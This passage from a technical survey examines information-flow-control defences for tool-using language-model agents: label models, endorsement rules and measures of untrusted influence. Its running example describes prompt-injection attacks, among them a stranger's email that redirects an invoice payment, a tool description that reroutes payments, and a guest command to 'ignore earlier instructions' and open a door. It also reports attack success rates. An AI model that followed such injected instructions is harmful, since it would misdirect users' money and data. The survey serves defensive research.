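The new label may therefore drop readers or add policies. It may also replace an owner with a principal who acts for that owner, since fewer programs would then have the authority to weaken the policy. Myers and Liskov proved that the rule permits exactly the safe relabellings.

Declassification needs authority. Let L_A contain a policy with no readers, {p: }, for each principal p whose authority the program holds. The program may then relabel L₁ as L₂ if:

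L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A

A policy with no readers is at least as strict as any other policy with the same owner. It therefore satisfies the rule for all of p's policies, so the program may weaken them or leave them out of L₂. Every other owner's policy must still have a match in L₂. For WebTax, L_A is {Preparer: }, so the program may relabel the form as {Bob: Bob} but not as {Preparer: Preparer}.

WebTax can also limit Preparer's authority to the small routine that releases the form, and run the rest of its code with no authority. An agent's developer can similarly give the firm's authority to the payment tool and none to the code that handles the model's output.

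### Lists of writers

In the integrity form of the model, a policy lists writers instead of readers. With the label {Firm: Manager, Harrow}, the firm guarantees that only the manager and Harrow Paper could have affected the value. A value with an empty label has no guarantee about who affected it.

The safe changes are the reverse of those for secrecy. Any program may add a writer or drop a guarantee. Removing a writer or adding a guarantee requires the owner's authority and is this model's version of endorsement. When a program combines two values that the same owner has vouched for, the owner's new guarantee lists the writers of both.

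Suppose the stranger labels the notice about the new bank account {Stranger: Harrow}, guaranteeing that only Harrow Paper wrote it. The payment tool requires a guarantee from the firm, and the stranger can't act for the firm, so his guarantee has no effect. If he writes in the email that the finance director has approved the change, that doesn't alter the label either.

Myers and Liskov noticed that integrity raises a problem that secrecy doesn't. A function that is supposed to add two numbers could return something else, which would corrupt the result even if both inputs were good. They therefore give every function an integrity label too, usually with its author as a writer, and join that label to whatever the function computes. In an agent, the function is the language model, so the model's provider is a writer of every response.

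### Six principals and one payment

The invoice example involves at least six principals, if "unknown authors" counts as one.

| Principal | What it contributes | What the firm wants it to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model | Nothing about this payment |
| Application developer | The system message and the agent loop | Which tools the assistant has |
| User (the manager, who acts for the firm) | The request | Whether to pay, and whom |
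| Tool provider | The payment tool and its description | The format of the call |
| Supplier (Harrow Paper) | The invoice | The price |
| Unknown authors | Web pages and unsigned email | Nothing |

Suppose Harrow Paper signs its email and the firm knows the key is genuine. The label of a draft payment that the model writes after reading everything is then:

```
system message      {Firm: Developer}
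manager's request   {Firm: Manager}
tool description    {Firm: ToolCo}
signed invoice      {Firm: Harrow}
the model itself    {Firm: ModelCo}
draft payment       {Firm: Developer, Manager, ToolCo, Harrow, ModelCo}
```

The firm can configure its payment tool to accept an amount from these five writers. If the context also contains a notice signed by another company, that company's name is added to the list and the tool rejects the amount. With only the labels T and U, the draft is labeled U in both cases, so a policy has to accept both drafts or neither.

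This advantage depends on the signature. Without it, anyone could have sent the invoice, and an honest label has to list a group, Anyone, to which everybody belongs. In the decentralized label model a member of a group acts for the group, so a policy that lists Anyone permits every writer and the other names become redundant:

{Firm: Developer, Manager, ToolCo, Harrow, ModelCo, Anyone} = {Firm: Anyone}

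One unsigned email, or one web page with a comment section, is enough to make the list of possible writers include everyone, which is equivalent to the label U. A secure connection identifies the website but not the person who wrote a review on it, and an attacker can pose as any number of reviewers. Myers and Liskov assume reliable authentication and warn that the label on an input channel must match reality. Lists of writers therefore help an assistant that deals with known suppliers much more than one that browses the web.

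### Sets without owners

Besides sets of possible writers, FIDES can use sets of authorised readers as confidentiality labels, which it intersects when data is combined. The example policies from Costa and colleagues pair these reader sets with just T (trusted) and U (untrusted) for integrity. The sets have no owners, which matters when data from two organisations is combined.

Suppose the firm lets its manager, clerk and auditor read its purchase records. Harrow Paper lets the manager and the clerk read its confidential price list. A report based on both has these labels:

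```
FIDES              {Manager, Clerk}
Myers and Liskov   {Firm: Manager, Clerk, Auditor;  Harrow: Manager, Clerk}
```

Both labels allow the same two people to read the report. If Harrow Paper later agrees to let the auditor see its prices, a program with Harrow's authority adds her to Harrow's policy. She can then read the report because the other company has already agreed. The FIDES label doesn't record who excluded the auditor, so somebody with authority over both companies' data would have to decide. An assistant that handles only one firm's data rarely needs to know who excluded a reader, and FIDES's simpler sets of readers are easier to configure.

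### A ranking that the model learns

Companies that train models handle multiple principals by teaching the model whose instructions take priority. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI currently sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

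The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the order of authority in an earlier version of the spec as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), ranks Anthropic, the businesses that deploy its models and those businesses' users in roughly that order of trust, and says the model should treat instructions inside a shared email as information. It relies less on fixed rules, though, and most of it describes factors and priorities for the model to weigh to reach an overall judgement.

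Such a ranking can settle questions that labels can't. Suppose the system message says to write in English and the manager asks for a letter to a French supplier. Both instructions and any resulting letter carry the label T, so a monitor can't use the labels to choose a language. The model has to work out what the developer meant and whether the manager may override it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a post from March 2026, gives a similar case, in which a user who asks for a roast can override a default policy against abuse but not a hard safety rule. A ranking also applies to free text, where ordinary code often has nothing to check.

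But nothing forces the model to follow the ranking. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A monitor that checks labels blocks the payment even if the stranger has convinced the model that he is the manager. The label can also stay with a stored draft for months, but a ranking leaves no record of whose text shaped the draft.

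Better training also wouldn't give Harrow Paper a single place in a ranking of sources, because the firm trusts it on the price but not on the bank account. Labels can express this difference if the amount and the account are separate arguments with separate policies. A model could also learn the exception, but it would then be applying norms about particular facts, not just ranking sources.

### Tool descriptions

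A tool description tells the model what a tool does and when to call it. The model is supposed to follow the description much as it follows the system message, but a third party often writes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools.

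Several defences avoid this problem by assuming that tools or their descriptions can be trusted. Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, assume that tools come from a trusted software kit. That is reasonable for a firm that writes its own tools, but less so for one that installs a weather tool from a public repository. The weather tool's description is in the context from the first turn, and it could contain an instruction to send every payment through a "verification" account.

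With a single-bit label, the developer has two bad choices. If the description is labelled U, every response is untrusted before the assistant has read any email, and a strict policy blocks all payments. If it is labelled T, the monitor can't detect the description's influence. If labels list writers instead, the payment tool can accept its own provider as a writer and reject WeatherCo. The assistant then couldn't pay anyone while the weather tool's description was in its context, so the developer would have to load only the descriptions that a task needs.

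### Delegation in ordinary language

The acts-for relation is exact but coarse, because it passes on all of a principal's powers or none. If the manager says "deal with Harrow Paper's email", she might want the assistant to pay the bill, answer a question or forward the message to a colleague. She doesn't mean Harrow ≽ Manager, which would let the supplier do anything she can. Myers and Liskov suggest splitting the relation into narrower ones, such as reading on someone's behalf, but somebody still has to translate her instruction into those narrower relations.

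Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, replaces the sentence with a scope that the person declares before the agent starts. A scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and the forbidden combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, trusted software outside the model combines the first agent's scope with the limits of the second agent's role:

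S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Delegation can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but it can't grant new permissions or lift existing prohibitions. If an assistant that may read email and make payments hands an invoice to a helper whose role is to read email, the helper can't make payments. Muruaga treats all natural-language instructions, including the user's, as data that never grants permission.

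To test the system independently of the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had obeyed the attacker. The system cut the success rate of attacks that sent data out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the part of AgentDojo, to zero. Checking calls against the declared task cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that manipulated data or settings from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agent's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in the other.

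A scope still leaves gaps, as the remaining 12.1% shows. Muruaga doesn't check the meaning of each argument. If the declared task includes payments and the firm hasn't defined each bank account as a separate resource, the payment to the stranger is within scope.

Surapani and colleagues explain this gap with two separate graphs. One records who passed authority to whom, and the other records where content came from. The first shows that the manager authorized the assistant to make payments, while the second traces this particular payment to a stranger's email. Tools appear in both graphs, since a mailbox is something the assistant has permission to read and also a source of hostile text. The decentralized label model already has a counterpart to the first graph in its acts-for relation and to the second in its lists of writers. A monitor needs both to catch the stranger's payment.

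### Many owners in one response

In 1997, Myers and Liskov considered handling implicit flows by treating a program as permanently tainted once it has looked at a restricted value, but they rejected this as too restrictive to be practical. Their compiler instead works out from the program's code which later steps could depend on the value. This analysis isn't possible for a language model, so agents that give a response the labels of everything in the context use the method that Myers and Liskov rejected.

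With several owners, the effect on secrecy can be severe. Suppose the assistant has read confidential price lists from Harrow Paper and a rival, and Harrow Paper then asks when its last delivery arrived. The reply carries both suppliers' policies:

{Harrow: Harrow, Firm; Rival: Rival, Firm}

The firm is the only permitted reader, so the assistant can't send Harrow Paper even a reply that contains only a date. The rival could consent to the release, but it has no reason to. In practice, the developer has to give each supplier a separate conversation, or have ordinary code fetch the date and put it in the message without passing it through the model.

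### When users disagree

Most agents have one role for "the user", even when several people give instructions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, found that the interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different people, so they had to put everyone's messages under a single role with each person's name attached. They describe the agent's task as choosing an action a that maximises

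Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a)

among the actions that an explicit policy permits. Uᵢ is how well the action serves user i, and wᵢ is that user's priority. The model isn't supposed to invent the priorities, which have to come from whoever runs the system.

In one test by Yang and colleagues, a chief executive orders a halt to a development project while an engineer asks to continue it and post updates on a personal blog, and the model has to list the instructions it accepts. Another test puts the model in charge of a salary database, where some users falsely claim to have authorization. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models and report that even leading ones often failed to keep priorities stable when users' aims conflicted, and that privacy violations increased over longer conversations. The test specified the authority levels, so the models failed to apply a ranking they were given, which is easier than working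 one out.

Secrecy labels settle disagreements about release automatically, because every owner has to agree. Integrity labels have no such rule for conflicting commands. If the manager says to pay Harrow Paper and the finance director says to wait, the label on a draft payment lists both as writers but doesn't show that one of them objected. As with the disputed delivery, the payment tool has to check a record of the hold, or the firm has to rely on the model to track who outranks whom.

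The program must identify who is speaking, and a name typed into the context isn't enough to do that. Ji and colleagues showed the danger in a smart home shared by an owner and guests. They put the owner's request to read the guests' messages in the same context as a guest's command to ignore earlier instructions and open the front door. The attack remained practical against models trained with SecAlign. Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, attaches security attributes to agents, tools and databases, tracks how information moves between them, and applies its policies outside the model. It stopped every attack in their benchmark tests.

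## When may untrusted model output be treated as trusted?

If the firm keeps no record of its own of what it owes Harrow Paper, the amount appears only in an email that anyone could have sent. To pay the bill, the assistant must pass that amount to the payment tool. Either the tool's policy accepts an amount labeled untrusted (U), or some part of the system endorses the amount, meaning that it relabels it as trusted. Whoever writes a policy that accepts U for this argument makes much the same decision as endorsing the amount, but makes it in advance for every payment.

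*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Noninterference forbids this, so a system that endorses anything gives up the full guarantee. It can still restrict endorsement to make it harder to exploit.

### Robust and transparent endorsement

An endorsement is robust if the untrusted value can't influence what the system compares it with or how the comparison works, so the value can only pass or fail. For example, a system can robustly endorse an account number in an email by comparing it with the approved list, but not by comparing it with a web page that the email links to, because the email's author chose the page. Seip and colleagues adopt this condition from work that also covers its confidentiality counterpart, robust declassification, which stops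 attackers from influencing the release of secrets.

An endorsement is transparent if whoever supplied the value could already read the information in it. Cecchetti and colleagues introduced this condition with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob each send a bid to an auctioneer they both trust, and the labels on the bids let neither of them read a bid alone. Bob doesn't know Alice's bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one" because the result is as secret as the bid it came from. If the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, Bob wins at the lowest winning price. Labelling Alice's bid as hers alone prevents this, because the rules then stop her bid from flowing into Bob's.

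Language models make this attack easier because a supplier can write the formula in English. Suppose the model's context contains both the invoice and the firm's confidential spending limit for paper, £3,000. The email gives the total as "the maximum your firm has approved", and the model answers £3,000, so Harrow Paper bills for exactly the limit without having seen it.

With the lists of writers and readers from the previous section, the transparency condition is roughly that every untrusted writer of a value must also be one of its permitted readers:

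```
                 untrusted writers    readers             endorse?
stated total     {Harrow}             {Firm, Harrow}      yes
copied limit     {Harrow}             {Firm}              no
```

A quarantined model that reads the email in an otherwise empty conversation can't copy the limit, because the conversation contains no secrets.

The 2017 definition of transparency relies on endorsement events recorded in the program's trace, so it depends on how the programmer wrote the code. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, replace it with a definition based only on what the program does. They compare two kinds of attacker. A real attacker can set untrusted data as a function of data he can't read, as Bob did, and an ideal attacker can't. A program p is secure if

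for every real attacker A, there is an ideal attacker A′ such that ⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A′⟧

The double brackets stand for the program's behaviour with that attacker, including what the attacker learns. The behaviour has to match for every possible starting state. An ideal attacker might guess £3,000 correctly once, but he can't guess correctly for every limit the firm might set, so the assistant that copies the limit fails the test.

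Kanniwadi and Myers also prove that, in a program that passes their type system's checks, an attacker who can interfere at any time is no more powerful than one who can interfere only where the program relabels data. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those places. They checked the proof by machine, but it covers a small imperative language whose programs are type-checked before they run. It does not cover an agent whose model writes code during the run.

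For robust endorsement in LLMbda, Garby and colleagues have no comparable definition. They show the difficulty with two programs, where u₁ and u₂ are untrusted values:

```
program A:   if endorse(u₁) then endorse(u₂) else nothing
program B:   endorse(if u₁ then u₂ else nothing)
```

Both programs return the same value with the same label, so a definition that compares only final results can't distinguish them. But in A, the attacker's first value determines whether the second endorsement happens, while B always performs one endorsement.

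### Restricting the form of the answer

A short answer from a fixed list gives an attacker little room, so a system might endorse it because of its type. Costa and colleagues build this into the labels of FIDES by pairing each security label with a type. The types form a lattice ordered by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A yes-or-no answer taken from an email is labeled (U, bool), and free text from the same email is labeled (U, string). A policy can then accept the yes-or-no answer in a consequential action and reject the free text.

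In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner needs some information from the emails to decide what to do, so it asks the quarantined model for a Boolean. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. The planner sees only one bit of untrusted data. Costa and colleagues consider a Boolean unlikely to carry an injection, but they left this mechanism out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it. Their report of zero successful attacks is therefore not evidence that the mechanism is safe.

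Garby and colleagues use a fixed set of tags, much like the categories in Willison's design. In their example, a tool sends an email only if its subject line is trusted. The program therefore has a quarantined model classify the incoming message, then endorses the resulting tag for use as the subject.

The program has to check that the answer is on the list, and in LLMbda the order of the steps matters:

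```
w = endorse(v)                                     w is a trusted copy of v
if w is "invoice", "reminder" or "other":          return w
otherwise:                                         return v, which is still U
```

Checking v before endorsing it doesn't work, because the email would determine which branch the program takes. Everything in that branch would therefore carry the label U, and endorsing v there would have no effect.

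Restricting the type doesn't help when the attacker's value has the same type as the honest one. £2,100 is as valid an amount as £1,200, and the stranger's account number has the same format as Harrow Paper's. Seip and colleagues wrote 78 tasks around such substitutions, for example a malicious copy of a software repository or an email address that looks like a colleague's. Attacks succeeded on 43.6% of the tasks in at least one of three runs against an unprotected agent built on Qwen3.8-27B, and on 38.5% in a single run against an unprotected agent built on GPT-5.6-Luna.

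CaMeL-CUA, which adapts CaMeL to working from a screen and limits the types of answers, never adopted the attacker's value in these tests. But it completed only 18.8% and 29.5% of the tasks with the two models, so it often failed without using any value. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a capable agent would adopt a substituted value if types were its only protection.

### Checking the value against something trusted

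SA-CUA, the agent that Seip and colleagues published in October 2026, endorses a value in two steps. A component that hasn't seen the value derives an expectation from trusted sources, such as the user's request or contact book. The expectation can be a single value, a short list or a pattern. Ordinary code then compares the value with the expectation. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but can get a chosen value endorsed only if it fits the expectation.

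In one example, a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. Asking a second model whether `termcolor` is the right package wouldn't be robust, because the second model has to read the name to judge it. The post's author could have supplied a longer "name" containing text meant to persuade the model that the package is right, along with instructions on where to send the user's data. This problem would remain even if the two models never made the same mistakes.

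Checking shell commands requires a grammar because no limit on characters can separate safe commands from harmful ones. `sudo apt-get install -y htop` and `rm -f ~/BankStatement.pdf` both consist of ordinary letters and punctuation, but the first installs a harmless program and the second deletes a file. SA-CUA parses a command into its program, subcommand, options and operands. The program and subcommand must match what the planner asked for, and each remaining part must pass the check for its type, so `htop` must pass the check for package names. SA-CUA rejects anything its parser can't model, including loops and unknown programs.

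Some requests give the system nothing to check the model's output against. If the user says "follow the instructions on screen", whoever wrote those instructions defines the task. SA-CUA therefore has a classifier that sends such requests back to the user before the agent starts. The user must describe the value well enough for the system to verify it, but doesn't have to name it.

On the 78 substitution tasks, no attack succeeded against SA-CUA. It completed 50.9% of them with Qwen3.8-27B and 69.2% with GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 53.4% and 60.3% for the unprotected agent. On one set of 99 ordinary tasks without attacks, SA-CUA completed about half with either model, while the unprotected agent completed over 90%. Many of the tasks it failed required acting on information that no trusted source could confirm. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets some condition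 when the only evidence is the seller's description.

Strong models still need these checks, though less often. In a small test of ten hard attacks, Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two phishing emails and sent a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Checking the recipient's address against the user's contact book would have caught the false address.

A check is only as reliable as the source it relies on. SA-CUA treats GitHub as an authority on which repository is genuine because many of its tasks would otherwise be impossible, even though anyone can upload material to GitHub. Louck's rule of two independent sources, described earlier, reduces the dependence on any one source where a second exists.

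Exact matching also limits what the email can contribute. If the firm's ledger already shows a debt of £1,200, the assistant can endorse a matching total from the invoice, but it could have taken the amount from the ledger instead. If the ledger shows only that the firm ordered paper for between £1,000 and £2,500, the assistant can learn the exact total from the invoice, but the inflated total also passes. A looser expectation lets the assistant learn more from the email but gives the email's author more control.

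### Asking a person to confirm the exact value

When no record can settle the question, the system can ask the user. *PerMIT* applies this approach to an agent's long-term memory. The planning model receives only opaque names for untrusted memories, and a quarantined model searches their contents. Before a value can reach a sensitive tool or the planner's context, it must pass a gate that shows the user the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

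*PerMIT* proves two properties of this design, with their core checked in Lean. Action Integrity means that every argument of a sensitive tool call is either something the user typed or a value the user approved, byte for byte, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity is a form of noninterference that allows for what the gate displays. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start from the same trusted state and have the same typed inputs, schedule and random choices, but different untrusted memories. Let D be everything the gate displays together with the user's decisions, and B everything the planner does. Then:

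D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) implies B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

So the stranger can't change the assistant's behaviour through a stored email unless something also changes on the manager's screen or in her answers. But the theorem doesn't show that she will notice the change. If the gate displays the stranger's account number and she approves it, the payment satisfies both properties.

The manager's approval also covers more than one payment. It applies to a value and a tool, and the assistant may reuse it without asking again, whatever the task, purpose, time or other arguments of the call. If she approves £1,200 and Harrow Paper's account for the payment tool, the assistant could pay the same bill twice or combine the approved amount with another supplier's approved account. Dongol's approval of one exact call, described earlier, is narrower but requires a new request for every payment.

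*PerMIT* lets a language model operate the gate instead of a person, and reports no successful attacks with model verifiers on a benchmark of injections that stay dormant in memory until a later session. By the standard of Seip and colleagues, though, a model that reads the value isn't a robust check, regardless of the benchmark result. A person who reads the value has the same weakness to some degree, because a paragraph of text beside the approve button might persuade them in a way that an eight-digit account number can't.

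Approvals can also accumulate across users who share a memory. Once enough different users or agents have approved an entry for a tool, others may use it without checking it themselves. If someone rejects an entry before it gains this shared approval, it can't gain it until a panel of later users has judged the entry, but anyone who confirms the entry personally can still use it. In experiments with up to 90 agents, no directly injected entry gained shared approval. Shared approval suits general knowledge, such as how to fix a phone connection, better than a supplier's bank details, which strangers can't verify.

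### How often the system has to ask

People who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* therefore counts how many times an agent would need a person to step in during the tasks it completes, including for every tool call that its policy doesn't allow automatically. The paper also introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the labels and policies and can ask the user to endorse a piece of data before the planner reads it.

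Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. An agent that reads the email without endorsement has to ask for approval ten times. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email once and then carry out all ten items. With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the averages over five runs were:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without asking | Requests to a person |
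|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Labels and policy checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 requests and FIDES only 7.8, although Prudentia completed slightly more tasks. Because the count leaves out failed tasks, an agent can also lower its count by failing at tasks that would need a person.

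The comparison also treats all approval requests as equal. Endorsing the email once is less work than approving ten calls, but it makes everything in the email trusted. If an attacker has added an eleventh item, the agent may carry it out without asking again. The user would have to find that item in the email, whereas a request to approve the eleventh call would show it on its own.

No people took part in these tests, which assume that a person would approve the calls in a successful run and stop any call that an injection caused. This assumption is reasonable for counting requests, but it leaves open whether seven careful decisions are safer than fifty hurried ones. The flooding attacks on a simulated approver described earlier suggest that the number of requests matters. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* leaves the design of the approval screen to future work.

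### Endorsement in LLMbda

LLMbda has an `endorse` command, which makes each relabelling visible in the program's code. It takes a target label and a value, and leaves the value itself unchanged. The result has the label

pc ⊔ (integrity of the target, confidentiality of the value)

where pc is the program-counter label, which records what influenced the program's path to this step. If the planner endorses the invoice total on a path that no email has influenced, the total changes from U to T. On a path that an email has influenced, pc is already U and so is the result. An attacker can't gain trust by getting a model to write `endorse` in its code, because code from a model that has read the attacker's text runs with pc at U.

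The rule takes only the integrity part from the target label. If it took both parts, a program could endorse the firm's bank balance as "trusted and public" and send it to a supplier. Garby and colleagues prove that this can't happen. Their main noninterference theorem covers programs that never relabel data. For programs that do, they prove a separate result about an observer who ignores integrity and sees every value that isn't secret. If two runs look the same to this observer at the start, their results are compatible, regardless of what the attacker writes or the program endorses. As before, the secrets may affect whether a run finishes.

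This theorem protects secrets but doesn't protect payments. The rule also doesn't check whether the supplier could have read the value, so it doesn't enforce transparent endorsement. In the spending-limit example, LLMbda would keep the £3,000 labelled as confidential but still let the program endorse it as the invoice total.

One endorsement can also let an attacker cause others. Suppose the assistant endorses Harrow Paper's note on how to process its invoices and passes the note to the planning model. The planner's conversation stays at T, so the code it writes next runs with pc at T, and any `endorse` in that code has full effect. A sentence in the note could then lead the planner to endorse an account number from another source.

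To stop such chains, Garby and colleagues add a mark, E, to the label of every value that has gone through an endorsement. Code written by a model may not contain the raw `endorse` command, only a wrapper:

```
robust_endorse(target, v):
    stop the program if v already carries E
    endorse v with the target label plus E
```

The mark stays on everything computed from the value, so the program can't endorse a later result based on it. A tool can also distinguish data that was always trusted from data that became trusted, because its policy must list E explicitly to accept the latter. However, the wrapper stops any program that attempts a second endorsement, even a legitimate one. The noninterference theorems still hold with the wrapper, but Garby and colleagues haven't stated formally what protection the mark provides.

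### The banking tasks without endorsement

Garby and colleagues tested how much their agent Randori depends on endorsement by removing the command for it and rerunning the 16 banking tasks, three times each, on two of their three models.

| Tasks completed, no attacks | With endorsement | Without endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

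With so few tasks, the figures alone don't establish a difference, but the reason for the drop is clearer. In three of the tasks, the agent must read a file and act on its contents, for example by paying the bill it describes. Since the file is untrusted and the actions require trusted arguments, no agent can complete these tasks under the policy without endorsement. Two of the three were difficult even with endorsement, which reduced the measured gap.

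Removing endorsement made no measurable difference to security, because both models had already resisted every attack when endorsement was allowed. In the two successful attacks described earlier, both on GPT-5.2, the label checks would have blocked the payment if the agent had been unable to endorse the replaced file. However, they would also have blocked payment of the genuine bill.

The restrictions on endorsement don't resolve this. Account numbers and amounts have too many possible values for a fixed list. The mark E wouldn't have stopped the attack either, since the agent made a single endorsement that its planner had chosen before reading the file. Garby and colleagues base the endorsement on the user's request instead. They argue that a user who says "pay the bill in this file" has delegated the choice of account and amount to whoever wrote the file, and that the endorsement only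 records this delegated trust.

### What an endorsement certifies

After an endorsement, the amount carries the label T, but what that label means depends on how the amount got it. For the £2,100 invoice, when the firm owes £1,200, the routes lead to different results:

| Basis for the endorsement | Is £2,100 accepted? | What the label then certifies |
|---|---|---|
| The answer must be a number | Yes | The amount has an accepted form |
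| The amount must match the ledger | No, if the ledger reflects the firm's own order and delivery records | The amount agrees with that record |
| The manager confirms the amount | Yes, if she approves it | She chose to pay this amount |
| The manager asked the assistant to pay the bill | Yes | She let the bill set the amount |

The manager's confirmation establishes whether she authorized £2,100, even if she is wrong about the debt. Only the comparison with the ledger is evidence of whether the firm owes the money, and it works because someone at the firm recorded how much paper arrived.

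## Can the influence of untrusted text on an output be measured?

A label of T or U records whether outsiders may have influenced a value, but not how much. If Harrow Paper's email sets only the delivery date in a confirmation, the confirmation is labeled U, and so is a payment order copied word for word from the email. The strict standard of zero influence rules out both. A measure of influence might let a developer permit the confirmation and refuse the payment order.

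Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* defines two such measures. Contamination is the amount of untrusted information that reaches a trusted output, and suppression is the amount of trusted information that does not reach it.

### Contamination and suppression

The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The entropy H(x) is the average uncertainty about x in bits, and H(x | y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows y. The mutual information I(x; y) is the difference between the two, so it measures how much y reveals about x. For a trusted input t, an untrusted input u and a trusted output o:

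```
contamination = I(u; o | t)
suppression   = H(t | o)
```

Contamination is therefore what someone who knows the trusted input can learn about the untrusted one from the output.

Suppose the manager's decision t is 1 for "pay" and 0 for "hold", an email supplies a bit u, and all four combinations are equally likely. A badly written program follows the manager when u is 0 and reverses her decision when u is 1:

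```
t = 0, u = 0:  o = 0          t = 1, u = 0:  o = 1
t = 0, u = 1:  o = 1          t = 1, u = 1:  o = 0
```

Anyone who knows t and sees o can work out u, so contamination is 1 bit. Someone who sees only o learns nothing about t, because each output is equally likely under either decision, so suppression is also 1 bit. Both can be 1 bit for a one-bit output because contamination measures what the email added, while suppression measures how much of the manager's decision was lost.

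Contamination and suppression don't always occur together. A program that outputs both t and u has contamination but no suppression, while the reverse is true if random noise replaces the email. Clarkson and Schneider separate the attacker's share of suppression from the program's own noise by taking the largest suppression that any choice of untrusted inputs can cause and subtracting the smallest. In the example, this gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

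Suppression also covers a case that noninterference misses. Clarkson and Schneider generalise suppression to program suppression, the uncertainty about the correct output that remains after seeing the actual one. The earlier assistant that pays every supplier £5,000 has no contamination, but its program suppression is as high as it can be because its payments give no information about the correct amounts. *Quantification of integrity* (2014), the journal version, notes that suppression has no interesting counterpart for confidentiality.

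A result can be wrong even when no information is lost. If the attacker in the example always sends 1, the program reverses every decision, but suppression is 0 because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it. An assistant that always paid exactly twice the amount owed would also have no program suppression.

Software can calculate both measures for ordinary code. *Automatically calculating quantitative integrity measures for imperative programs* (Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, 2015) does this for a small programming language. It treats a program's runs as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with known probabilities. This approach might work for a short payment tool, but not for a language model.

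### How much an attacker can choose

A simpler measure, which Clarkson and Schneider credit to Newsome, McCamant and Song, is the logarithm of the number of outputs an attacker can cause. Suppose an email can determine who gets paid:

```
one of 8 approved suppliers      log₂ 8      = 3 bits
any 14-digit account identifier  log₂ 10¹⁴   ≈ 46.5 bits
```

These are upper limits, which hold however cleverly the attacker writes the email. They also explain the appeal of the type-restricted answers in FIDES.

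The number of bits an email contributes does not measure the harm it can do. If the firm has a £400,000 payment ready and an email determines only whether it goes out today, the email contributes at most 1 bit. A 14-digit reference number copied from an invoice onto a receipt contributes up to 46.5 bits and may do no damage. A monitor that allowed 3 bits per email would let the email control the payment but block the reference number. As with any other policy, the developer still has to decide which outputs matter.

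An average can also understate an attacker's influence. Suppose one email in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the assistant pay, and no other email does. Over ordinary mail, contamination averages about 0.011 bits, but an attacker who knows the phrase will send it every time. The relevant measure is channel capacity, the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the emails, which here is 1 bit. Clarkson and Schneider expect the maximum contamination to be the highest rate at which an attacker can contaminate the user, but leave the proof to future work.

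Counting possible outputs can't measure influence on a model that samples its words, because almost every output is possible after any email. Mutual information can, but like the total variation distance, it doesn't distinguish sensible changes from harmful ones. In the earlier example with two mailboxes, if both are equally common, the mutual information between the mailbox and the next step is only 0.087 bits. About 70% of that comes from the assistant asking the manager more often when the stranger's notice is present.

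Small amounts of influence can add up over many calls. Sixteen choices among eight suppliers carry up to 48 bits, enough to encode any 14-digit account identifier if some part of the program combines the choices. Forty-seven yes-or-no answers would also be enough. A limit on the influence per call therefore bounds the total only if the number of calls is also limited.

Adding up the influence measured in each call can overcount when the untrusted input stays the same. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program reveals the last bit of an untrusted value in one run and the last two bits in the next. The total is 2 bits, not 3, because the second run repeats a bit. This overlap doesn't limit an attacker who can send a new email before each run.

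### Keeping only the inputs that matter

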